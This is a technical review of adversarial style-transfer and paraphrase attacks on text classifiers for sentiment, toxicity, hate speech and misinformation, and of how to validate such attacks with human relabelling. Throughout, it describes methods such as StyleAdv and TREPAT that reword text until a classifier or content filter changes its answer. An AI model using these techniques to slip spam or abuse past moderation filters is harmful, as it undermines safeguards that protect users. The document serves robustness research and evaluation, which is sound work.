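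STRAP could still preserve the sentiment of most texts it rewrites. The search keeps rewrites that receive a new label, and a rewrite whose sentiment has changed is especially likely to receive one. If STRAP changes the sentiment in 50 out of 1,000 rewrites and the classifier correctly relabels 90% of them, that gives 45 correct new labels. If the classifier also mislabels 5% of the other 950 rewrites, that adds about 48 real errors. Only about half of the successful attacks are then valid, although STRAP preserved the sentiment in 95% of its rewrites.

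Multiplying the success rate by validity gives a rough corrected figure. For StyleAdv against BERT, 91.5% × 49.5% is about 45%. The same calculation gives 23% for SCPN and less than 1% for the GAN. By this estimate, StyleAdv found a real error for nearly half of the texts, which is a serious weakness in a classifier with 92% accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the 200 examples are typical of the successes against BERT and that the majority of the judges was right. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 39% to 52%. A more careful search might do better, because StyleAdv stops once it has a success, even an invalid one, when further tries might have found a valid rewrite of the same text. No similar correction is possible for hate speech or news topics, because people checked only the sentiment examples.

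### What repeated tries do to the success rate

The limit of 50 queries has a large effect on the results. If each rewrite fools the classifier with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* rewrites succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 5%, the result is 23% for five tries, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. StyleAdv's 91.5% success rate against BERT is what fifty independent tries would give if each had a 4.8% chance of success. BERT misclassified 8.3% of the ordinary test sentences. The 4.8% and 8.3% aren't directly comparable, because the attack starts from texts that BERT classified correctly. Still, an attack can succeed more than 90% of the time even if the classifier labels most restyled texts correctly.

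The same arithmetic applies to the rewriter's mistakes. If 5% of rewrites reverse the sentiment, again independently, then fifty tries will produce at least one reversal for 92% of texts. The attack would record a 92% success rate even against a perfect classifier. Such mistakes can't fully explain StyleAdv's results, because the human check found that about half of the successes were valid. But without such a check, a high success rate after many tries is almost uninterpretable.

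In reality the tries are not independent, because some texts are easier to flip than others. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a system that paraphrases questions to expose wrong answers, reports that a small question-answering language model failed on 34% of questions with one paraphrase and on 74% when at least one of five paraphrases caused a failure. Independent tries would have given about 87%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that models give a larger number of distinct answers as the number of paraphrases of a benchmark question grows.

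Because of this clustering, the average error rate can't be calculated from the attack success rate. If every text were equally easy to flip, a success rate of 91.5% after fifty tries would imply that the classifier errs on 4.8% of rewrites. If instead the classifier misclassified every rewrite of 91.5% of the texts and no rewrite of the others, the same success rate would imply an error rate of 91.5%. The actual error rate is presumably between these two figures.

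### The worst rewrite and the average one

A tester can avoid this problem by measuring both quantities. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for a set of texts, each with many altered versions. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the classifier gets every version right. The average-case score is the share of versions the classifier gets right for each text, averaged over the texts.

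They applied both to RoBERTa, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and at least 100 versions of each with typing errors. The model had 95.3% accuracy on the originals. With the fewest errors, its average-case score was 90.1% and its worst-case score was 35.5%. With twice as many errors, the scores were 84.5% and 13.5%. The classifier therefore looks fairly robust or very fragile, depending on which score is used.

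The errors in these results are also strongly clustered in particular sentences. The model's average score was 90.1%, so it misclassified about one version in ten. If those errors had fallen at random, it would have classified hardly any sentence correctly in all 100 versions, but it did so for more than a third. Typing errors are not a style, so the size of the gap between the two scores may be different for restyled text. However, the average score will be higher than the share of texts classified correctly in every version whenever a classifier gets some versions of a text right and others wrong.

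Whether the worst-case or average-case score matters depends on who writes the texts. A spammer can keep rewording a message until it gets through the filter, so the worst-case score is the relevant one. A customer who complains politely writes one complaint and doesn't check how a sentiment classifier labels it, so a company that wants to know how many polite complaints it will miscount needs the average-case score. StyleAdv's success rates estimate worst-case failure within 50 tries and five styles. They show that someone who can query the classifier repeatedly can easily find errors, not that the classifier usually misclassifies text in the style of the Bible or a tweet.

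### Attacks with large language models

Later attacks replaced STRAP with language models that restyle text on instruction. The closest to StyleAdv is TREPAT, which has a language model rewrite parts of a text, splits each rewrite into small changes, and combines these changes until the classifier's answer flips. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) tested TREPAT on classifiers for propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news, with the same limit of 50 queries.

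Przybyła and colleagues compared six instructions. Two named a style, formal or informal, while the others asked the model to rephrase, paraphrase, simplify or change the text. The best instruction always named a style unlike the source's: informal for news and encyclopaedia text, formal for social media. This comes close to the control that StyleAdv lacked, since the same model rewrote the same texts with and without a style. The researchers' score combines how often the attack succeeded with how similar the rewrite was to the original. Compared with a plain request to rephrase, the best style raised this score by 7% to 25%, depending on the task.

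Most of the attack's effect, then, came from rewording the text, and the style added a modest amount. That amount may be slightly inflated, because it is the difference between the best of several instructions and a single alternative. But TREPAT makes only as many changes as it needs, so its final texts are only partly restyled. A complete change of style could have a larger effect.

A simpler version of the attack submits the model's rewrites whole. With the chosen styles, it flipped BERT's prediction for 64% of the fact-checking texts, 56% of the propaganda texts, 30% of the hyperpartisan articles and 17% of the rumours. The piecemeal version succeeded less often (14% to 44%) but stayed closer to the original meaning. Classifiers built on Google's newer 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models were not consistently more robust than BERT.

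The ranking of attacks also depended on how many queries each was allowed. BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces single words, first tests how much each word matters to the classifier. The news articles averaged 709 words, so this testing used up its 50 queries and the attack failed on every article. At 250 queries, another word-replacement attack had an advantage over TREPAT. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state the query limit.

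Language models prompted to classify texts are vulnerable too. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *From Insight to Exploit*. Their attack, which ran for up to eight rounds, succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% and 52% of texts in two spam collections, 65% of false political claims, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive tweets. Most of these figures come from samples of about 100 texts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do. Different attacks also tended to succeed on the same texts, which is further evidence that errors cluster.

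Hate speech was the hardest task for StyleAdv and the easiest for this attack, probably in large part because this attack's rewrites did not always keep the correct label. Sultana and colleagues inspected their rewrites of hateful and toxic texts and found that they were often less aggressive than the originals. In one tweet that rated a woman's looks, the attack replaced an insult with "this person". The classifier's new answer may well be correct, but the attack counts it as a success. A language model had checked the rewrites and approved them as similar in meaning. It also approved a rewrite of a false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a government loan guarantee. The rewrite said that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and might have a different label.

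These findings fit the guess about abusive words. A rewriter that leaves the words in place seldom changes the classifier's output, and removing them often removes the abuse too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports paraphrase attacks that succeeded on 80% to 92% of texts against three hate speech detectors, with averages of 12 to 20 queries, compared with 31% to 59% for StyleAdv. But the rewrites scored only 0.45 to 0.57 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, where identical texts score 1, so many may no longer have been hateful.

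An overall success rate can also hide a large difference between labels. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 and human volunteers up to ten tries to fool a classifier trained to separate truthful from deceptive personal stories. The classifier was based on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive, while people succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions. Yet the classifier's overall accuracy after the attacks was nearly the same, at 46% for Llama's rewrites and 48% for the human ones.

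The researchers' analysis of the texts suggests that Llama made generic changes that the classifier associates with truthfulness, whichever label it was aiming for. Lost content probably doesn't explain the result, because human judges found that Llama's rewrites fitted summaries of the stories as well as the originals did. A tester would have concluded that the classifier was almost defenceless after attacking only deceptive stories, or almost immune after attacking only truthful ones. StyleAdv's published rates combine positive and negative reviews, so they can't show whether STRAP's rewriting pushes reviews towards one label.

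## Whether people agree that a rewrite keeps its label

Judges found that about half of the StyleAdv rewrites that changed the classifier's answer on film reviews had not kept their original label. Sometimes the label changes because a poor rewriter drops a fact or adds praise. But a rewrite could keep every fact and still read differently because its tone has changed. Researchers disagree about whether the classifier's new answer is a mistake in that case.

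### Whether tone is part of the meaning

Qi and colleagues consider style irrelevant to most tasks because they treat it as independent of what a text means. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) concludes from the same idea that restyled texts can serve as extra training data for most tasks that don't concern style. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) state that, in general, the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does. Their exception is classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label.

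There are good reasons to keep the original label when a rewrite changes only the tone, even for sentiment, since a polite complaint about cold food is still a complaint. Keeping the label also prevents developers from excusing every classifier error as a result of the change in tone.

The view that a rewrite can change the label is most persuasive when the label concerns feelings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* that anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction are part of what a speaker means. In their example, a customer insults a company over a slow delivery and a model rewrites the message politely. The polite version still complains about the delivery, but the service agent misjudges how upset the customer is. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the related possibility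 that uncontrolled style transfer changes the correct labels of sentences.

Much of the disagreement is about what a sentiment label records. For Yelp reviews, it usually records the writer's verdict. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) follows the common practice of treating four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. Rewriting a review doesn't change the stars the customer gave, but a reader of the rewrite has only its words, and "I wish it were in vanilla" may no longer reveal that the writer hated the product. A classifier could recover the verdict from such a text only by luck. The fairer standard for testing is therefore the label that careful readers give the rewrite. Under this standard, tone can affect the label, and researchers can measure how often it does.

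### Formality and sentiment

Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, report that changing a sentence's formality often softens its emotional tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 200 sentences in each of five settings. A sentiment classifier detected shifts in 14.0% of general sentences, 17.5% of those in the style of reviews and 24.5% of those in the style of social media. The researchers explain the softening by saying that formal language favours politeness and distance over emotion.

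That explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. The published prompts for this analysis ask GPT-4o to make formal sentences informal, but showing that formality softens a text would require the reverse. The review prompt also asks for "clear positive/negative sentiment", so GPT-4o was partly following instructions when it changed the sentiment. No person checked the labels, so some of the shifts may be classifier errors.

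The errors the researchers found by reading the rewrites are more convincing. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, turned a neutral sentence about Tony Blair's work as a peace envoy into one about "shady Blair, just messing around". Most readers would call the new sentence negative, so a sentiment classifier that changed its answer would be correct. Three people also judged whether rewrites kept the original meaning. By majority vote, 85% of the rewrites did when the researchers had trained GPT-4.1-nano on 3LF, their dataset of sentences in informal, casual and formal versions.

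Yu and colleagues built 3LF because they doubted that the usual training data contain much formal language. The standard benchmark, GYAFC, pairs informal sentences with formal versions written by people. A conventional classifier rated 91.1% of about 100,000 GYAFC sentences labelled formal as formal. GPT-4o, using a stricter definition, rated only 9.8% of a sample of 1,000 as formal. Three people then examined the data more closely and confirmed that it often mixes casual and formal language.

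The definition explains much of the gap. It requires features such as hedging ("it appears that"), passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs, so a correct, plain sentence like "Blue is my favorite color" can fail. On sentences that people had rated as extremely formal or extremely informal, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time and the better of two older classifiers 91%. They must therefore disagree mostly on the sentences in between, and GYAFC seems to contain many of these. In an earlier study that Yu and colleagues cite, people rated GYAFC's formal versions at only 0.38 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3.

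The older model T5-large, trained on GYAFC, kept the meaning of 87.5% of sentences. This was the best result in the study, largely because the model copied its input or barely changed it. A tester who uses such rewrites may conclude that the target classifier handles "formal" text well when it has hardly seen any. Stronger restyling would test the classifier more, but it also gives the rewriter more chances to change the meaning.

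### Removing abuse but keeping the anger

Detoxification offers a cleaner way to study tone, because the rewriter has to remove insults without hiding the writer's displeasure. Wang, Liu and colleagues built ToxiRewriteCN, a Chinese dataset of 1,556 toxic texts with rewrites that stay as angry or disappointed as the originals. A language model drafted the rewrites, and three native speakers accepted or corrected them. These annotators received 5,132 candidates and discarded 2,856 as too toxic, even though earlier filters had already removed hate speech. The dataset therefore shows that abuse can be removed from selected texts without removing the anger, but it offers little evidence about other toxic texts.

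The researchers also had 17 language models rewrite the toxic texts. A classifier they had trained to separate toxic, neutral and polite text labelled between 5% and 22% of each model's rewrites as polite, which here means the model had removed the emotion. The automatic content-similarity score was between 92 and 96 out of 100 for every model, so it barely reflected these differences.

For each of 100 toxic texts, annotators compared a polite rewrite with one that kept the tone and picked the one that better preserved the writer's intent. They chose the version that kept the tone in 79 cases. This is good evidence that tone is part of what people think a message conveys. It does not show that 79% of polite rewrites have the wrong sentiment label, because the annotators were not asked to label sentiment.

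### Judging a sentence with its context

The text before a sentence can also affect what it means. Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, had language models rewrite sentences with and without the preceding text, then asked three people to compare each pair. In one example, someone asks what others would do in a zombie apocalypse, and the reply is a crude joke about suicide. A model given only the reply rewrote it as "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die". Given the question as well, it wrote "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse". The first version reads as a cry for help, and a classifier that detects people at risk should label it differently from the joke.

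Across 90 detoxified sentences, annotators judged the rewrite made with context more natural and fitting in about half of cases and the one made without it in about a fifth. The rest were ties. The preference was weaker for formality (about 50% to 30%) and too small to be reliable for reversed sentiment (about 35% to 30%). Agreement among annotators was modest. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.31 over the three tasks.

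Sentence-level similarity scores barely predicted these preferences. Scores based on shared words correlated at 0.09 with people's judgements of overall fit. Adding the preceding text to the source before calculating the score raised the correlation to 0.60.

The annotators always saw the context, so the experiment doesn't show how their judgements would have changed without it. Context did seem to matter in a pilot with Yelp reviews, though. Yerukola and colleagues gave up on collecting those judgements partly because text classified as neutral seemed positive when it belonged to a positive review. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about a sentence if one read it alone and the other read the whole review.

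If the target classifier receives single sentences, annotators should label single sentences too, since otherwise the test penalises the classifier for lacking information. But annotators need the context to judge whether the rewriter kept what the writer intended.

### What people make of adversarial texts

The largest human studies of adversarial text examine attacks that replace individual words. The failure rates they report may not apply to style transfer, but their methods do. The studies also show how much the results depend on what annotators are asked.

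Morris and colleagues studied two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten people compare every altered text with its original. The annotators rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. One TextFooler example changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the sentences share most of their words.

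They then added a grammar checker and tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until people agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept their meaning. On the three sentiment datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also block rewrites that keep their label, and the annotators had judged meaning, not labels.

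Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative. The texts appeared in random order, and no participant saw two versions of the same text in this part. Participants' labels matched the dataset's for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. Later, participants saw altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had been preserved.

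| Attack | Readers gave the original label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 |

Attacks that preserved more of the meaning usually preserved the label more often. But PWWS and Kuleshov had the same score for meaning and differed by 12 points in how often they preserved the label. People gave TextFooler's examples the original label nearly as often as they did unaltered texts, although Morris and colleagues' annotators doubted that the examples kept the meaning.

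The 71.9% is not itself the share of altered texts that kept their label, because readers also disagreed with the dataset about 11% of the originals. Suppose that a share *v* of the altered texts kept their sentiment, that the others reversed it, and that readers departed from the true sentiment as often as they did on the originals. Then

0.719 = 0.888*v* + 0.112(1 − *v*)

which gives *v* ≈ 78%. But perhaps the damaged texts had no clear sentiment and readers guessed. Replacing 0.112 with 0.5 gives *v* ≈ 56%. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, because it forced people to choose between positive and negative.

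Xu and colleagues had avoided this problem by letting annotators answer "cannot tell". The annotators saw only the altered text when they judged its sentiment, and the researchers sampled equal numbers of attacks on positive and negative texts. The researchers argue that no automatic measure can replace human annotation, since whether a label survives is "inherently a human decision".

AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled from 14 kinds of attack or test in *Adversarial GLUE*, gives the clearest figures on how often people can't agree. Five trained annotators labelled each candidate from the automatic attacks that needed checking. The researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. Of the examples people read, 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so between 30%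 and 50% passed. The researchers say in the abstract that around 90% of adversarial examples changed the meaning or misled annotators, which overstates what people found. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples, mostly for failing to fool other classifiers or altering too many words.

On the sentiment task, Fleiss' kappa was 0.26 for the attacks' unfiltered output and 0.52 after filtering. Some increase was inevitable, because the filtering removed the texts on which annotators disagreed.

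### Labelling the rewrites afresh

These studies suggest a procedure that a tester can apply to restyled text:

1. Write down what the label means before anyone sees a rewrite. For sentiment, state whether annotators should report the opinion that the text conveys or the emotion in its wording, and include a mild complaint among the examples.
2. Draw a random sample of all the rewrites and a separate one of those that changed the classifier's answer. Take equal numbers from each original label. The first sample measures how reliable the rewriter is, and the second measures how many apparent errors are real.
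3. Mix in unaltered texts and generic paraphrases, and never show an annotator two versions of the same text. If people label paraphrases as consistently as originals but struggle with polite versions, the tone is probably responsible.
4. Train annotators on clear cases. AdvGLUE required 85% correct answers on practice examples. Borderline polite texts don't belong in this quiz, because it would exclude people for reading them differently from the tester.
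5. Have at least five people label each text without seeing the original, the intended style or the classifier's answer. Offer "unclear" as an answer. An annotator who has read the angry version may find its anger in the polite one.
6. Count a label as settled if at least four of the five choose it. Treat everything else as unclear, and report the agreement for all texts before removing any.
7. Only then show the originals, if the tester also wants to know whether the meaning survived.

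Suppose a tester makes polite versions of 200 negative reviews, and the classifier labels 60 of them positive. The apparent error rate is 30%. Annotators find that 150 of the 200 are still negative, 10 have become positive and 40 are unclear. Of the classifier's 60 positive answers, 25 are on texts that are still negative, 26 are on unclear texts, and 9 are correct. The error rate on the texts that are still negative is therefore 25 out of 150, or 17%. Counting every unclear text as negative would raise the rate to 51 out of 190, or 27%. Reporting both rates shows readers how much the result depends on texts that the annotators couldn't label.

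## Tests with fixed rewrites whose labels people have checked

Some researchers prepare a fixed set of rewrites and have people check the labels before running any classifiers. Unlike an attacker, who keeps rewriting a text until the classifier fails, they don't select rewrites for the errors they cause. The error rate therefore estimates how often a classifier fails on ordinary restyled text.

### Casual English and Singlish

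In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of change to existing test data. Most alter a single feature, such as the spelling of a word or the voice of a verb, but two restyle the whole text. One makes it casual, turning "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer". The other puts it into Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, turning "He would not say no" into "He dun wan say no".

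The researchers discarded rewrites that differed from the original by more characters than expected, then paid annotators to check the rest in two stages. In each stage, they assigned four people to each text, and at least two of the four had to pass the quality checks.

In the first stage, annotators saw each original and its rewrite and judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change and whether the result was fluent. They accepted 93% of the casual rewrites, the highest rate of any test, and 86% of the Singlish ones, which only people in Singapore judged. In the second stage, people labelled each rewrite without knowing the original's label. They could also answer "neutral" for sentiment or "not sure" for other tasks, and the researchers dropped texts that got these answers. About 100 texts remained for each test and task.

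This procedure largely removes the problem that affected half of StyleAdv's apparent successes, because a rewrite that reverses the sentiment gets a new, correct label. It also excludes borderline cases, such as a mild criticism that casual wording made sound neutral, so the results describe only restyled texts whose sentiment is still clear.

### A score that counts every change

Otmakhova and colleagues compare each model's answers on the originals and the rewrites with an "unrobustness" score:

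*U* = 100 × (1/*N*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of texts, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model labels original *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the rewrite. Suppose a classifier labels 8 of 10 reviews correctly. After the reviews are rewritten in a casual style, it gets one of those 8 wrong and one of the other 2 right. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but *U* is 100 × 2/10 = 20.

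The score counts the improvement because a model that classifies a review correctly only when it is casual still depends on how the review is written. If there are two labels and the rewrite preserves the correct one, *U* is the percentage of texts on which the model changed its answer. It is a good measure of instability, but it can't show whether casual writing makes a classifier less accurate. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the researchers ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 with a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run.

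### How much style mattered

The researchers trained three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) on each task and prompted five large language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The table averages *U* over each group. The tasks are classifying sentiment in film reviews, deciding whether the last turn of a dialogue contradicts an earlier one, deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to, and finding and classifying names. For names, the score uses the change in F1 instead of right and wrong answers. The three trained models' published casual-style scores on the name task are identical to their scores for changes of length, possibly by mistake, so the table leaves those models out.

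| Task | Models | Casual | Singlish | Passive voice | Typos | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Trained | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 22.9 |
| Sentiment | Prompted | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 16.9 |
| Contradiction | Trained | 11.3 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 33.0 |
| Contradiction | Prompted | 4.8 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 28.2 |
| Pronouns | Trained | 17.7 | 19.1 | 37.2 | 7.1 | 24.5 |
| Pronouns | Prompted | 14.6 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 4.5 | 24.3 |
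| Names | Prompted | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

Both kinds of restyling affected the models more than typos did, though for names the difference was negligible. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent, natural changes do more damage than corrupted text. Their conclusion holds for these tests, but a casual rewrite alters many words while a typo alters one, so the comparison doesn't show that restyling does more damage than typos for the same amount of change.

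Negation had a larger effect than style in every row. Unlike a change of style, negation often changes the correct label, as it did for 53% of the sentiment texts. A model can therefore lose points either by keeping its old answer or by changing it.

The passive-voice column is the most useful comparison because changing a sentence to the passive voice is plain rewording. It affected the models at least as much as casual style did in every row but one. Singlish stands out more, particularly for contradictions, where the prompted models scored twice as high on it as on the passive voice. For sentiment, then, there is little sign that casual style causes more trouble than plain rewording.

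With about 100 texts per test, differences between individual models are uncertain. On casual reviews, BERT scored 9 (95% interval 5 to 16) and GPT-5 scored 3 (1 to 9), so the intervals overlap. All eight models are older than the best current ones. Warning GPT-5 that someone had altered the text, and how, made no consistent difference, and its score on casual reviews stayed the same.

BERT's 9% is far below the 91.5% that StyleAdv achieved against BERT, also on sentences from film reviews. The rewriting systems and styles differ, but StyleAdv's fifty tries per text probably explain much of the gap.

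### Everyday polishing of scientific claims

People often ask a language model to improve their writing, which can change a text's style without anyone intending to fool a classifier. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects models that decide whether a table or figure supports a scientific claim. Each of the 788 claims is paired with both the original evidence, which supports it, and an altered version, which refutes it, so a model can't do well by responding to the wording alone.

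An OpenAI model rewrote every claim in five ways: correcting the grammar, improving the fluency, matching the style of a conference, making the claim more persuasive to reviewers, and making it more cautious. It made two more versions by inserting a single word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy". Eleven models with 2 to 38 billion parameters then judged each claim ten times. A model's share of "support" answers served as its probability that the evidence supports the claim.

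Accuracy mostly held steady. The clearest drops came with cautious rewrites, when scoring required a model to judge a claim correctly with both versions of the evidence. One Gemma model's score fell from 61.0% to 55.7%, and one InternVL model's fell from 20.8% to 13.5%.

The probabilities moved more consistently. A cautious tone raised the probability of "support" in all eleven models, by 0.02 to 0.06 when the evidence supported the claim and by 0.02 to 0.09 when it refuted it. These shifts seldom changed the verdict because most probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that style could matter more for harder or more subjective questions, where a model is less certain.

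The shift may not have been an error. "Approximately 46.6% of participants" is a weaker claim than "46.6% of participants", so more tables would support it. When the researchers removed rewrites with a hedge just before a number or comparison, the shift remained about as large in the one model they checked. But people judged that about a fifth of the remaining cautious rewrites had also changed the meaning.

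That human check covered four of the seven kinds of rewrite. Four of the researchers compared rewrites with their originals, without being told which instruction had produced them, and found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of 391 judgements. They often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning, and the share each person rejected ranged from 4.7% to 32.7%. They also didn't relabel the rewritten claims against the evidence, so the study's labels are less reliable than FLUKE's.

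### Generated counterfactuals for a toxicity classifier

Several years earlier, researchers at Google also had people approve the rewrites before testing the classifier on them. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested whether Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, gave harmless comments a higher toxicity score for mentioning a religious or sexual minority.

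They took a prompt written for style transfer and replaced the style instruction with one such as "make this not about Muslims". Google's LaMDA language model produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment, and automatic filters chose the best. One comment about headscarves and Muslim women became a comment about yarmulkes and Jewish men. This rewrite changes the subject rather than the style, but the label should still be "non-toxic".

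Three of the researchers rated 191 rewrites of comments that mentioned Islam. They judged that 96% kept their label, but only 62% met all the requirements, which included fluency, similar meaning and no remaining reference to Islam. Only approved rewrites went to the classifier. Its toxicity scores for these were on average 0.15 lower than for the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A simpler method, which replaced words about Islam with Christian equivalents from a list, lowered the score by only 0.08. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier associates religion in general with toxicity, in which case swapping one religion for another would not reveal this bias. However, the two averages cover different comments because each method succeeded on different texts. The study reports changes in score rather than errors because each website that uses the classifier can choose its own threshold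 for removing a comment.

### Few direct tests of politeness and formality

Few studies appear to have made texts more polite or formal, had people check the labels, and then run a toxicity, intent or sentiment classifier on the rewrites. Yu and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on rewrites that changed formality, but nobody checked those labels. Several other studies come close in different ways.

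For toxicity, the closest thing to such a test is a by-product of work on detoxification. In *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, Gusev (2022) had five crowd workers label each output of systems that rewrite abusive Russian comments, then ran two toxicity classifiers on 3,642 of these texts. The classifiers were 86.4% and 90.3% accurate, but only 355 of the texts were still toxic, so a rule that always answers "non-toxic" would also be 90.3% accurate. The better classifier's F1 score, which reflects how well it finds the toxic texts, was 51.3%.

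In one of the texts that remained toxic, a system had changed "what kind of bastards are these people!!!" to "how bad are these people!", which removes the swearing but keeps the contempt. A classifier that mainly looks for rude words would probably miss it. But Gusev doesn't report how the classifiers did on the original comments, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the rewriting.

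*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) isolates one feature of tone, addressing the reader directly, and compares language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of these same groups.

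Comments that use "you" often could also differ in other ways, so the researchers edited the pronouns too. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they" in place of "you". Its labels had also wrongly shown toxicity rising as replies get deeper, where people address one another more often. Replacing "you" throughout a sample removed two thirds of this false rise. Courtesies often add a "you", as in "could you please send me the data", so a polite rewrite might make such a model more likely to flag a harmless request, although Yue and Vance didn't test this.

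*TyDiP* (2022) reports another test that nearly fits this section, but nobody rated the politeness of its sentence pairs. The test uses a politeness classifier released with *TyDiP*, a collection of requests in nine languages, and compares its scores on informal and formal versions of sentences. The classifier scored the formal version as more polite in about 70% of pairs, though it often gave both versions the same label. Formal requests may really be more polite, so without human ratings the result shows that the classifier responds to formality but not that this is an error.

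*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) describes a test of models that turn a network operator's request into measurable service targets. Each of the 716 requests has three rewrites: one with an added opening and closing, one with a new structure, and one written as a hasty list with typos and shortcuts such as "pls". A reviewer checked that each rewrite called for the same targets as the original. The hasty list is a kind of casual style, but the models output a set of targets rather than a label from a fixed list.

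One reason for the shortage may be that people find it easier to recognise politeness than to agree on whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of language models playing a social game, two researchers checked rewrites that used different politeness strategies. They chose the same strategy for 43 of 52 items (kappa 0.77). Their kappa on whether the meaning had survived was only 0.14, because one reported far more losses of meaning than the other.

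### Separating the tone from the rewriting

If a classifier fails on polite rewrites, a generic paraphrase control can show how much of the failure comes from rewriting alone. The claim verification study suggests that this share can be large. Averaged over the eleven models and both kinds of evidence, a cautious tone changed 11.1% of verdicts, while correcting the grammar changed 8.0%. The main difference was that the cautious rewrites pushed the probabilities in one direction, whereas the grammar corrections had little consistent effect.

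*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has a suitable design for the control, although it tested question-answering models. The study gave GPT-4.1-mini two nearly identical prompts, both asking for different wording with the same meaning. The plain prompt also suggested a structural change, such as reordering the clauses or using the passive. The other named a tone, such as formal, casual or polite.

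Plain and toned paraphrases went through the same filters. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then had one language model check that the question was the same and another check that each version implied the other. On about 1,250 pairs, human judgements agreed with the filters 92% to 98% of the time. The main results combine both kinds of paraphrase, so they don't isolate the effect of tone, but they show that rewording can change many answers while barely changing accuracy. On one set of factual questions, a small model's answers to the original wording were as accurate as its most common answers across the paraphrases, but the two sets of answers differed on 23% of questions.

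With both kinds of rewrite, the effect of tone is

error rate on toned rewrites − error rate on plain rewrites

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 150 complaints as negative. It then mislabels 25 of the polite versions (17%) and 19 of the plain paraphrases (13%), all of which people have confirmed are still negative. Since plain paraphrasing alone produces a 13% error rate, politeness accounts for 4 of the 17 percentage points.

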